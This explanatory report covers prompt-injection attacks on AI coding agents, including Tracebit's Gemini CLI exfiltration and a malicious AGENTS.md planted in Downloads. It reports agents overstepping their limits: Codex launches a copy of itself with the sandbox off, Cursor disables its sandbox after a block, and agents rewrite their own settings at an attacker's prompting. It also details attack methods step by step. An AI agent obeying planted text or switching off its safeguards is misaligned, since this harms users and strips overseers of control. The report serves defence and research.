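# Social engineering of AI coding agents that can read files, run commands and change settings

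## What a coding agent can do on a developer's computer

A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and often use the network to finish a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor. A developer types a request, such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent works through it step by step, usually on the developer's machine and under the developer's account.

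Social engineering means using a believable pretext to get someone to do something harmful, as a phishing email does. Coding agents read a lot of text from strangers and then act for the person who started them, so a pretext can now work on the agent as well as on the person. The usual technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. If it works, the agent may run the attacker's commands even though the developer never chose to open a malicious program.

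### The tool loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent works, and the other products follow much the same pattern. The program on the developer's machine combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The program, rather than the model, carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another call, and a single request can involve hundreds of calls. The loop is simple to build, taking 18 lines of code in the small research agent that Valente (2026) built to document the design in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*.

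A model's context is everything it can read at a given step. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, this includes the conversation, file contents, command output and instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. Instruction files are plain text files that the agent loads as standing guidance for a folder. The user may have typed only one line of the context. Models retain nothing between queries, so the program resends the history each time. A sentence from a file that the agent opened early on can therefore still be in the context many steps later, when the model is choosing a command.

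When a developer asks an agent to fix failing tests, it might run the test suite, read the errors, find and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again, all without being told which files to open. The agent chooses each step based on earlier results, which makes it useful but also gives whoever wrote the error message or the source file some influence over what it does next. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* adds that the steps will probably differ each time, even for the same request, so nobody can work them out in advance.

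Older assistants only suggested code. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates inline completion to 2020–2022, chat assistants to 2022–2024 and agents to 2024 onwards. With the older tools, the editor often selected the context in advance, whereas an agent can fetch more of it through tool calls (*Agentic Much?*, 2026). According to *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successful injection against a chatbot produces harmful text that the user can still read and reject, but one against an agent can run a command before the user can reject it.

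### What the attacker controls and wants

Most of this research assumes an attacker with little access. Maloyan and Namiot's weakest attacker can post an issue, a code comment or a pull request (a proposed change) in a repository, or publish a web page, but has no access to private systems. A stronger one can also publish skills, which are reusable sets of instructions and sometimes scripts for agents, or MCP servers, which are helper programs or remote services that give an agent extra tools. Neither attacker can edit the vendor's instructions to the model or reach the developer's machine except through the agent.

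An agent can be attacked even when the repository is clean. The threat model in *CARI* (2026) assumes that the attacker controls only a live component the agent interacts with during its work, such as a backend service, a test harness or a logging system, and hides instructions in its responses. An error message is enough to carry them. The attacker cannot make the agent contact that component, so the attack depends on the developer's own task leading the agent there. The same limit applies to planted repositories and web pages.

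Attackers mostly want credentials, source code or lasting access. Credentials are probably the most valuable, since a token from a developer's machine may give access to cloud accounts and to code that other people install.

An attacker who manipulates a coding agent acts with the developer's rights. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can use "any command you could run". *Local AI Agent*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, states that an adversary who controls the agent's behaviour gains the agent's level of access. The attacker does not have to defeat the operating system's account protections, because the agent's commands run under the developer's account. Approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse an action, and sandboxes, which limit what a process can reach, can narrow this access.

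### Reading, writing, running commands and changing settings

**Reading files** gives an agent access to secrets. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that developer machines often hold access tokens in the project folder, as well as proprietary source code and keys for logging in to other systems. To steal them, an attacker also needs a way to get the data out, such as a network request. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack in which a planted issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site, leads an agent with a broad access token to read private data and put it in a pull request. Blocking the network does not always keep data from leaking. In tests for NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the company's security testers often extracted credentials through the chat window when they had no direct connection out.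 This requires an attacker who can talk to the agent, which someone who has only planted a file normally cannot do.

**Writing files** can let an attacker run commands even if the agent has no command tool. A developer's machine runs some files automatically, including the start-up file that a terminal loads whenever it opens, so commands an attacker gets into such a file will run later. NVIDIA's guidance also describes changes to the configuration of ordinary developer tools that redirect sensitive data to an attacker's address. Attackers can use the project's own code too. Liu and colleagues found that switching off an assistant's terminal access did not fully stop their attacks, since the assistant could write malicious calls into source files that the developer would run in the normal course of work.

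**Running commands** lets an agent do both of the above, as well as use the network, install software and run any other program on the machine. This is hard to police by looking at the command, because installing a library can run code supplied by its author, and running a test suite runs whatever the tests contain. An agent that could do neither would be of little use for programming. According to NVIDIA's guidance, once a command has started another process, the agent program can no longer see or control what that process does.

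An attacker does not need to know where files are stored on the developer's computer, because the agent can search for them and adjust its approach, as it does when fixing a bug. When Liu and colleagues planted an instruction to find cloud credentials, the assistant first searched the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder because the first attempt was inefficient.

**Changing settings** can alter what the agent may do, which helper programs it starts and which servers it connects to. Settings files are easy to confuse with instruction files because both are often small text files in the same project. But an instruction file only adds to the model's context. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) relies on Anthropic's description of instruction files as context rather than enforced configuration, and so accepts that the agent may ignore them. The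 program surrounding the model applies a settings file regardless of how the model would interpret it.

Changing settings can therefore remove the limits on the other three kinds of access. Maloyan and Namiot describe a 2025 case in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. An attacker placed text in an issue or a code comment, and the developer asked Copilot to look at it. The text presented a settings change as part of the fix. Copilot, which could write to its own settings by default, made the change, which turned off approval for every later tool call. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025 by requiring explicit user action to turn on automatic approval.

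Settings can also start programs directly. A hook is a command in the settings that the agent runs at a fixed point, such as the start of a session, and the entry for a local MCP server includes the command that launches it. NVIDIA warns that hooks and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. Another setting determines which server receives the agent's requests. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a Claude Code vulnerability in which a project's configuration could send all of the agent's traffic, including authentication tokens, to an attacker's server.

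A change to an agent's settings can outlast the session in which it was made, because closing the session discards the conversation but not the settings file. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* notes that such a change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. A hook committed to a repository can also reach everyone who copies the repository. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case, the Mini Shai-Hulud attack of May 2026, which compromised about 323 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Its payload added a session-start hook to Claude Code's settings and a similar task to those of the editor VS Code. These ran the credential stealer again and searched the disk for more repositories to infect. Clearing the agent's conversation history or using a better model would not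 have stopped this, because ordinary code did all the spreading.

Instruction files can also carry an attack from one session to the next. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* observes that an agent has no way to tell entries the user wrote from entries a malicious skill inserted. Unlike a hook, which runs automatically, a planted instruction takes effect only when the model follows it.

### Why models follow planted text

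Prompt injection got its name in 2022. Indirect prompt injection is the form that matters most for coding agents. The attacker never talks to the model, but plants text where the model will read it. Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*.

The name "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says he thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix. A programmer can pass the user's input to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next.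 David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confusable deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can trick into using them.

Vendors try to help models distinguish users' instructions from tool output. Codex, for instance, gives each item in the prompt a role that indicates how much weight the item should have. Developers also train models to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models register these labels internally. They placed identical passages under different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity. When they relabelled real user messages as tool output, the classifiers still gave a 76–88% probability of user text across four models, so writing style counted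 for more than the label.

How much a command registered as user text also predicted whether an attack succeeded. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts against an agent whose task was to summarise a web page. Each page hid the same command to send out a secret file, but the wording around it varied. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least like user text to 70% where it registered most like it. The classifier work is the most direct evidence for why a label alone is weak protection, though it covers only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and may not describe the largest current models.

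A further difficulty for coding agents is that some instructions in files are legitimate. A project's build notes, for example, are meant to be followed. Valente's research agent has a standing prompt to follow any instructions supplied with the workspace, as local guidance. A model that refused every instruction it found in a file would be safer but would fail at much of the work.

It is unclear whether these attacks can be fully prevented. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and OpenAI called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025). Ye and colleagues instead treat the problem as a failure of perception that better training or design might fix. NVIDIA's testers report that newer models are harder to manipulate, but that someone with enough time and expertise can still manipulate nearly all of them.

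### Deceiving the developer and deceiving the agent

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classifies prompt injection as a kind of social engineering in which the model is misled. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly look like ordinary social engineering. It compares the agent to a customer-service employee who works for one party and hears from outsiders all day, some of them dishonest. NVIDIA's testers found that telling an agent they were debugging or were administrators often worked.

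An attacker can deceive the developer into copying a repository, installing a skill, approving a command or declaring a folder safe. The attacker can also deceive the agent, through text that the developer may never see. If the harmful step triggers an approval prompt, the attacker may have to deceive both, because the agent asks the developer to allow the step and the developer has to find it plausible.

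In a demonstration that NVIDIA presented in August 2025, testers created a fake software library and planted an issue in its repository. The issue claimed that the Windows version was broken and gave a command to reproduce the error, which fetched and ran the testers' code. NVIDIA thought a human reviewer would probably notice that the library had no Windows version and that the command downloaded something from a stranger, but a demonstration agent from Anthropic, asked to help with open issues, ran the command. Cursor warned the user and refused to run it.

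So the testers moved the download into the installation script of a second fake package, and opened a pull request that added this package to the library's dependencies. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it fetched the proposed changes and installed the dependencies to test them, which gave the testers remote control of the machine. This was a staged attack on 2025 software, with Cursor set to run commands automatically, and NVIDIA gives no success rate. The second version deceived Cursor about what the package was, and contained no suspicious instruction for it to reject, since installing dependencies is a normal part of testing a change.

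Some attacks work without deceiving the model. Liu and colleagues cite a Claude Code vulnerability in which a malicious project configuration file ran code before the program asked whether the developer trusted the folder. The developer had not typed a request, so the model had not yet been given anything to do. The attacker only had to persuade a person to open the project.

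## A request to describe a codebase: Gemini CLI in 2025

In July 2025 the security company Tracebit published an attack on Google's Gemini CLI that began when a user asked the agent to describe a project. The agent followed instructions planted in the project and sent the user's credentials to an outside server. Google fixed the flaws before publication. The case is still one of the easiest to follow, because the attack combined three faults that can be examined separately.

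Gemini CLI runs in the terminal, the window where developers type commands. Mullen and Salva (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, announced it on 25 June 2025 as a free, open-source agent that could explain code, change files and run commands. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Gemini CLI*, noted that it followed Claude Code in February and Codex CLI in April, so the three largest AI labs all now had such an agent.

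### Why an overview needs tool calls

Tracebit gives "Tell me about this repo" as an example of a request that could set off the attack. People often ask for this kind of description. Anthropic's *Common workflows* suggests that people new to a project start by asking Claude Code for an overview. The request mentions no file or command and seems to need only an answer.

A popular project may be in the model's training data, but the model has no information about the copy on this machine until the surrounding program fetches some of it. Even to summarize one named document, the model must first request the file-reading tool, as Google's *Gemini CLI tools* explains.

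To describe a whole repository, the model must also find out which files there are to read. It might list the top folder, open the README (the file that describes the project), search for the place where the program starts and read a few source files. Each result is added to the context and affects the next tool call, so the model reads an instruction planted in the README just as it is deciding what to do next.

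Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, recorded 408 runs of a research agent on six real repositories, with tasks such as describing the architecture or tracing how a feature worked. The agent used partial evidence to choose where to look and decided when it had seen enough. It never changed a file or ran a program, but only because the researchers had given it no tools for doing so.

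Gemini CLI had tools for reading files and running commands. A request for an overview goes to the same agent, with the same access, as a request to rewrite the project. The wording of the request makes some actions more likely but rules none out. In Bolin's example from Codex, the model reads a README by running a shell command, so even reading the file uses a tool that can run other programs.

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in real repositories and found that the attack's success rate against Codex varied up to 4.5-fold depending on the task. They did not test requests for an overview.

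According to Google's *Tools reference*, Gemini CLI must get the user's confirmation before it edits a file or runs a shell command, but not before it lists, searches or reads files. A user who asks for an overview of a codebase may therefore see no prompt until the agent tries to run a shell command. Tracebit's attack depended on how the user answered that prompt.

### The demonstration, step by step

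Tracebit's repository had two files, a harmless Python script and a README. The README contained the full text of the GNU General Public License, a long and very common software licence, with instructions to the model hidden inside it. Tracebit reasoned that an experienced engineer would recognise the licence within a few words and stop reading, but Gemini would read the whole file. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag flaw in Google's AI coding assistant*, Tracebit also used the hidden text to tell the model not to reveal the instructions to the user.

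The attacker needs someone to download the repository and ask Gemini CLI about it. Tracebit suggests this could be an engineer looking over an open-source library, or a company checking code a job candidate has submitted. An attacker may also be able to plant text in an established project. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a more resistant design for coding agents, classes the README as untrusted because any contributor can modify it.

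In Tracebit's video, the user asks Gemini to look at the codebase. The agent reads the README, where planted instructions lead it to ask permission to run a shell command. The command, a harmless text search of the README for setup instructions, looks like a sensible step in describing a project.

The user can then allow the command once, allow it for the rest of the session or refuse it, according to Google's *Execute shell commands*. Tracebit expected many users to choose the session-wide option for a search program, because a first search often doesn't find what they want. That choice puts the program on an allow-list until the user closes Gemini CLI.

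The model next requested a command that started with the same search program but had other commands joined to it on the same line, as developers routinely do. Gemini CLI checked only the first program's name against the allow-list, so it ran the whole line without asking the user again. The added commands collected the user's environment variables, which are named values that a terminal passes to the programs it starts, and sent them to a remote server. Developers often keep access tokens in these variables.

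Gemini CLI normally shows the commands it has run, but a display bug hid the harmful part of this one.

By then the user had given only two inputs and had seen a description of the project and an ordinary search. The attack worked with the default settings, without the user declaring the code trustworthy or switching on any automatic mode. Tracebit adds that the same method could have deleted files or given the attacker remote control of the machine.

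The attack depended on the session-wide approval. If the user had allowed the search only once, the second command would have triggered a new prompt. Tracebit calls the method reliable but doesn't say how many times it ran the attack, so there is no success rate to compare with later experiments. The company sells decoy credentials that raise an alarm when an intruder uses them, which gives it a commercial interest in attacks like this one.

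The evidence for the weakness in the command check is stronger because other people found it too. Wong noted on the blog Cryptologie that allowing Gemini CLI to run a program that only prints files would also allow any command joined to it. Tracebit lists Wong's finding as one of several independent discoveries in the month before the fix.

A victim would have had trouble working out what had happened. Tracebit found that the local logs seemed to hold only what the user had typed, without the model's replies or tool calls. Tracebit could suggest little more to worried users than searching for planted text in the folders where they had run the agent.

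### What fixing each fault alone would have changed

If Gemini had ignored the text planted in the README, it would have described the project without asking to run the search, and the attack would have failed. But the command check would still have been weak, and the next planted text might have been more persuasive. Warning the model doesn't reliably prevent these attacks either. In some of their web-page attacks, Ye and colleagues followed the hidden command with forged reasoning, written to look like the model's own, that concluded the action was allowed. In the example they print, the agent sent out the secret file even though the user had told it to beware of malicious commands in the page.

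If the command check had worked properly, Gemini CLI would have asked before running the added commands, and the user could have refused. That would have helped little if the prompt hid part of the command, or if the user had just approved one search and approved another without reading to the end. Still, this fault had the most definite fix, because a programmer can make a check look at every command on a line. Prompt injection has no comparable fix. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, classifies the case as prompt injection but traces it to the two functions that checked commands.

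Fixing only the display would have made the theft visible but not prevented it, because the command had already run by the time the user could see it. The user could then have cancelled the stolen tokens before the attacker made much use of them.

Google's update dealt with both the check and the display. When Tracebit repeated the attack on the new version, Gemini CLI clearly showed the malicious command and required the user's approval. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* reports that the agent now asks about every command in a line, even when the line starts with one the user has already allowed. Google's later documentation describes the same approach for the lists that restrict which commands the agent may run at all. The program splits a line into separate commands, checks each one and blocks the whole line if any is forbidden.

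Even if an agent checks every command, approving programs by name is still risky. Many ordinary developer tools have options that make them do much more than their names suggest, so a user who allows a tool may also be allowing those options. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audits agents, reports in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) that attacks through such options are common. Splitting command lines correctly is also difficult. In *Exploiting a parsing flaw in Gemini CLI to execute any command*, a researcher writing as xplo1t-sec describes another fault in how the agent interpreted commands. Google accepted it as valid in October 2025, more than two months after the earlier fix.

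### Google's response

Tracebit reported the attack on 27 June 2025, two days after the release of Gemini CLI. Google first graded it P2 for priority and S4 for severity, on scales where a lower number is more serious. On 23 July it raised the grades to P1 and S1 and passed the report to the product team. Version 0.1.14, which contained the fix, came out two days later, a month after the tool's first release. Tracebit published its account on 28 July, the date the two companies had agreed.

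Google saw a draft of Tracebit's account and replied that its security model for the agent centred on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing". Gemini CLI could run inside Docker or Podman, which isolate software in containers, or use Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. Anyone who chose not to use a sandbox would see a warning in red text throughout the session.

Tracebit confirmed that it had run its test without a sandbox and that the red warning text was on the screen, but pointed out that running without one was the default for anyone who installed and ran the program. This weakens Google's reply, since many users would never have made the choice it describes. The warning also mentioned only the missing sandbox, so users could not tell from it that a command was stealing their credentials.

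A sandbox could have limited the damage, depending on its settings. To protect the environment variables, it would have had to hide them from the agent's commands or block the connection to the attacker's server. Google's current documentation recommends sandboxing for people exploring new projects, as Tracebit's imagined user was doing.

A sandbox also can't contain commands that run before it starts. In April 2026 Google fixed another flaw in Gemini CLI, rated 10, the maximum severity score. An outsider could get malicious content loaded as the agent's configuration, and the resulting commands ran before the sandbox started, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI CI RCE* (2026).

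Most individual users have since had to move to another tool. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Gemini CLI would stop working on 18 June 2026 for people on Google's free and personal paid plans. Those users could switch to a new agent, Antigravity CLI. Business customers and developers who pay for API access kept Gemini CLI.

### Codex and Claude Code at the time

Tracebit also investigated OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and neither appeared to be vulnerable. An attacker would have had to get past two defences. Both tools analysed commands more carefully than Gemini CLI did before checking them against an allow-list, and their models seemed more resistant to the planted text in Tracebit's tests.

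Tracebit wrote that the protections in the other tools it tried made the attack "impossible". That is a strong claim, since Tracebit describes its tests only briefly and doesn't say how many attempts it made or how far it adapted the planted text to each model. The result does show that the weak command check was a flaw in Gemini CLI rather than unavoidable in a coding agent, since two competing products, Codex and Claude Code, had already avoided it. But later attacks reached both of those products by other routes.

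## Instruction files that change an agent's settings: the planted AGENTS.md of 2026

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026) describes an attack that worked on both Codex and Claude Code. Forever, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, found a malicious instruction file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. A coding agent had read the file and was about to install malware when Forever's software stopped it. The attacker wrote the file to make an agent change its own settings, so that the attack would continue in later sessions even if the user deleted the file.

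### What instruction files are for

An instruction file saves a developer from telling the agent the same things in every session, such as which tools to use and how to run the tests. Codex, Cursor and other agents read the common format, AGENTS.md, while Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md, and that it also searches the folders above the current one. An AGENTS.md in Downloads can therefore affect a session that the user starts in a subfolder.

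Agents give these files more weight than most other text they read. Vaughan (2026), in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, explains that Codex loads AGENTS.md before it starts work, keeps it for the whole session and treats it as trusted. A README, by contrast, usually reaches the model only if the model opens it, and then as tool output. The extra trust is reasonable in an ordinary project, where the developer has usually written the instruction file or at least had a chance to read it.

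In Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI, the model mistook part of a document for instructions. AGENTS.md is meant to hold instructions, so a model that obeys a planted one is using the file as intended, but the instructions come from an attacker. Training a model to distrust instructions in tool output is therefore unlikely to help much against a planted file.

An agent may act on the file before it handles the user's request. In a demonstration by Backslash Security, a user asked Codex to say hello while it was running in a mode with fewer restrictions than its normal interactive mode. Codex first ran a command, given in the project's AGENTS.md, that copied the user's cloud credentials to another file.

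At least one criminal has exploited the weight agents give to instruction files, using their own agent. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish article on research by the security company Check Point, describes an attacker who used Claude Code to break into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first, so the attacker put instructions for penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) in CLAUDE.md, and all later sessions adopted them. Nobody tested whether the same text would have worked if typed into the chat, so the case shows only that the method was convenient and worked.

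### How a file can get from a web page into Downloads

A web page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. In Forever's demonstration, the download begins when the visitor clicks away from the page. The security engineer Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page and received an AGENTS.md containing harmless text. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files to Downloads by default without asking, while Brave asked for approval. The first three do show a notification, so Forever's description of the download as silent is slightly too strong. Operating systems' checks on downloaded programs don't apply, because the file is plain text.

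There may be no one at the screen to see the notification, because agents increasingly browse the web themselves. Forever says about a quarter of the agent sessions it monitors open a real browser. An agent could visit the attacker's page during one task and find the file in Downloads during another.

Someone still has to start an agent in that folder. Gal Weizman, one of the report's two authors, told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the folder, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on those customers' machines. These numbers show that the habit exists but are little help in estimating how common it is among developers. Forever's customers are companies, so one employee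 may be enough for a company to be included, and Clubic doesn't give the total number of sessions for comparison with the 1,300.

According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Antunovic points out in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI this approval carries over to every future session. The contents of Downloads can change completely after the user approves the folder, and strangers can cause the change.

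### What Forever found on the customer's computer

The agent was trying to install function-color, an npm package that other security companies had already identified as malicious, after a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Blocking a known malicious package is routine, and Forever investigated further only because the instruction to install it came from a text file in the Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines.

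Forever blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran, so the customer suffered no known harm. Forever could not find out how the file had reached the computer, and nobody at the customer knew. The user might have downloaded it by mistake, for example, or another program might have written it. Forever's demonstration shows only that attackers could drop agent instructions into Downloads folders from the web, although the subtitle of its report states that they are doing so.

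It is also unclear what the package would have done. David, drawing on an analysis by the security company Checkmarx, writes that the campaign delivers malware to Windows systems. But the planted file relied on a macOS-only program for the installation. This suggests that the customer's computer was a Mac, on which the malware might not have worked.

The discovery is still good evidence that someone outside a laboratory has written an AGENTS.md to hijack a coding agent. It doesn't show how often this happens, since Forever reports one file on one machine. Cornelißen notes that the report also advertises Forever's product and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

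### The test on Codex

Forever ran the attacker's unmodified file in an isolated virtual machine. When a user opens Codex in Downloads and gives it any task, Codex first adds an MCP server with a name like "project tools" to the settings file that applies to the whole computer. The command that starts this server installs a package called function-color, and Codex then installs it in the same session. David adds that the installation went through a macOS program for launching background jobs, which, according to Forever, put it outside Codex's control.

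The attacker's file was 13 kilobytes long, and the harmful part came near the end, disguised as tool setup to be done before the user's task. Help Net Security reports that Codex refuses a short request to install the package, and that the document's length and dull tone helped it avoid the same refusal. The disguise made the settings change believable, since developers do add MCP servers and install packages when they set up a project.

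Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. In most of these attempts, Forever replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator, and ran the real package only once. The figure is good evidence that Codex would carry out the steps in the file, but one run is too few to tell whether it would have been more cautious with the real package.

Codex's sandbox was on at first. According to Cornelißen, it blocked network access, and Codex got round this by starting another copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off. Cornelißen quotes Forever as saying that the model itself wrote the option that switched them off, whereas David says that the planted file contained an instruction to use it. Weizman later said that agents in the Downloads research had bypassed their own safeguards without asking permission, according to Help Net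 Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). That fits Cornelißen's version slightly better. The difference matters for defence because a filter could look for an instruction to leave the sandbox, but there would be no such instruction to find if the model supplied the option itself.

Neither Cornelißen nor Help Net Security states which approval setting Codex had, how many attempts Forever made or which model it used. The approval setting could change what the 90% success rate means. In one setting OpenAI documents, Codex runs only known-safe reading operations by itself and must ask before any command that could change something, so the rate would depend on a person repeatedly approving its requests. If Codex never had to ask, the rate would reflect the model's behavior alone. Neither account explains how Codex wrote to a settings file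 outside Downloads while the sandbox was still on.

### The test on Claude Code

For Claude Code, Forever wrote its own file, a CLAUDE.md loosely based on the attacker's. The researchers found Claude much harder to fool and had to choose a different goal, which was to change the setting that determines which server receives Claude Code's requests. The planted file presented a new address as the company's internal gateway. The request was plausible because some companies do route such traffic through their own servers, but this address belonged to the researchers.

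Claude saved the change in about 50% of attempts. When it did, its later requests went to the researchers' server, along with the login token that keeps the user signed in. When the researchers sent a captured token to Anthropic's real service, the service accepted them as the user. This let them take over the account without running any malicious program on the computer.

An attacker who controls the address also controls the agent. The program on the developer's machine carries out whatever tool calls the server returns, on the assumption that the model wrote them. The next time Claude Code starts in the folder, the attacker's server can answer in place of the model and return commands to run with the sandbox turned off. Claude's training to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because Claude is no longer choosing the commands.

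The researchers also tried to reach this stage without waiting for a new session. Their file contained an instruction to start a helper agent, which connected through the false server immediately. This let them run code in the same session in about a fifth of tests. Some press accounts, including VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), give 50% as the rate of code execution, but Help Net Security and Cornelißen both give it as the rate of the settings change.

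Claude Code normally asks the user to approve a change like this one, and the model often refuses a change that looks wrong. Cornelißen credits the approval prompt with stopping the attack in half the cases. But it isn't clear from either account who answered the prompts or what approval setting the researchers used. If they approved every request, only the model's refusals stopped the attack, and a careful user would have been safer than the figure suggests. They could just as well have switched some prompts off. The accounts also don't describe the state of the sandbox while Claude was making the change.

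The two results show that the same general method works on agents from two companies. They shouldn't be used to compare the products, because the files had different authors and goals, and one test involved installing a package while the other involved a change of address.

### Why a settings change outlasts the task

The attacker needs the model to obey only once, because the changed settings file stays on the disk after the session ends. In the Codex attack, Codex launches the false MCP server the next time it starts, before the user has typed anything. The planted AGENTS.md is no longer necessary by then, so emptying the Downloads folder doesn't stop the attack.

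The change also spreads the attack to other folders. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* explains that Codex has one settings file for the user and optional files for each project, which it loads only when the user trusts the project. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* adds that hooks in the user's settings don't depend on whether the user trusts the project. An attacker who adds an entry to the user's file therefore reaches sessions in every project on the computer, including those with a company's private code, even though the folder with the planted file may have held nothing valuable.

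The change in the Claude Code test was narrower because it went into the settings of a single folder, but the stolen token works from any computer until someone cancels it. VPNLab advises anyone who finds a planted file to delete it, remove unfamiliar settings by hand and replace their tokens.

### Whether there is "nothing here" to patch

Forever's report states, "There is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch." It argues that an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. According to VPNLab, neither company commented on the research. Both already advise people to start an agent in a specific project's folder.

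The argument is sound for reading the file, since developers want agents to follow instruction files. The comparison with browsers is less helpful to Forever's case, because browser makers have done a good deal about phishing, including adding warnings on known phishing sites. For the attack to work, the agent also had to be able to change its settings and the program had to accept the new values, both of which vendors control.

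Vendors could protect the settings files by preventing an agent from writing to them or by requiring the user to confirm each change separately. A 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, had earlier let an agent alter its own settings, and Microsoft patched it. Settings kept inside a project are harder to protect. *BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat presentation on such attacks, notes that an agent must be able to modify its project to be useful, but the settings there may contain commands that run at launch. The file that Codex changed is easier to protect because it lies outside the project and an agent seldom has a good reason to edit it.

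Codex already offers some protection of this kind through profiles that, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, can make chosen files read-only or block access to them entirely. But a user has to set up a profile, and it may not work as expected. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its own Codex users, reported in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of the configuration. This finding is about reading rather than writing, but it is a reason to test a profile before relying on it.

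Any such lock also has to hold when the agent tries another way to do what was blocked. In Forever's later research on built-in browsers, Cursor's sandbox blocked a command, and the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the attacker's page contained no instruction to do so. A rule that the model can disable, or that doesn't cover the other processes it starts, would probably have failed against the planted AGENTS.md as well.

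Vendors can also limit what a project's settings may do. OpenAI's Codex, for example, accepts a new server address only from the user's own settings file, not the project's. The same rule in Claude Code would have blocked the redirection in Forever's test, at least in the form the researchers used. Companies with a legitimate gateway would then have to enter its address in each user's settings or distribute it centrally. Claude Code administrators can push out settings that a local file cannot override, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026). Neither rule is enough without the other. Forever's Codex attack wrote directly to the user's file, where the limit on project settings has no effect.

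Anthropic has treated related problems as flaws. ETN reports a fix for a Claude Code vulnerability, found by Check Point, that also redirected traffic to an attacker's server. By July 2026, Anthropic had released three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files, according to The Hacker News (2026). Those attacks have much the same effect on the user as the one in Forever's test, but their harmful settings came with the project. Forever may see no bug because the agent in its test wrote the settings itself, following instructions in a file.

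Agents could also treat instruction files from the web with suspicion. Windows can label a file that came from the internet so that other programs handle it more carefully, as text/plain's *Downloads and the Mark-of-the-Web* explains. An agent could check for this label and ask the user before loading the file. More simply, it could refuse to load instruction files from Downloads. That would inconvenience few people, because hardly anyone keeps a project's instructions there, and it would build the vendors' advice into the product.

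There is some precedent for calling misplaced trust in a folder a vulnerability. *CVE-2026-35603* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes AI coding tools that accept settings from a Windows folder that any user of the computer can write to, and the finding is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws. The Downloads folder is a similar case, except that an outsider needs only a web page to put a file there.

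"Nothing to patch" is true of the instruction file but not of most of what happened after the agent read it. Forever also has a commercial reason to prefer the stronger claim, because a gap that vendors cannot close gives customers a reason to buy monitoring.

### When a dependency writes the file

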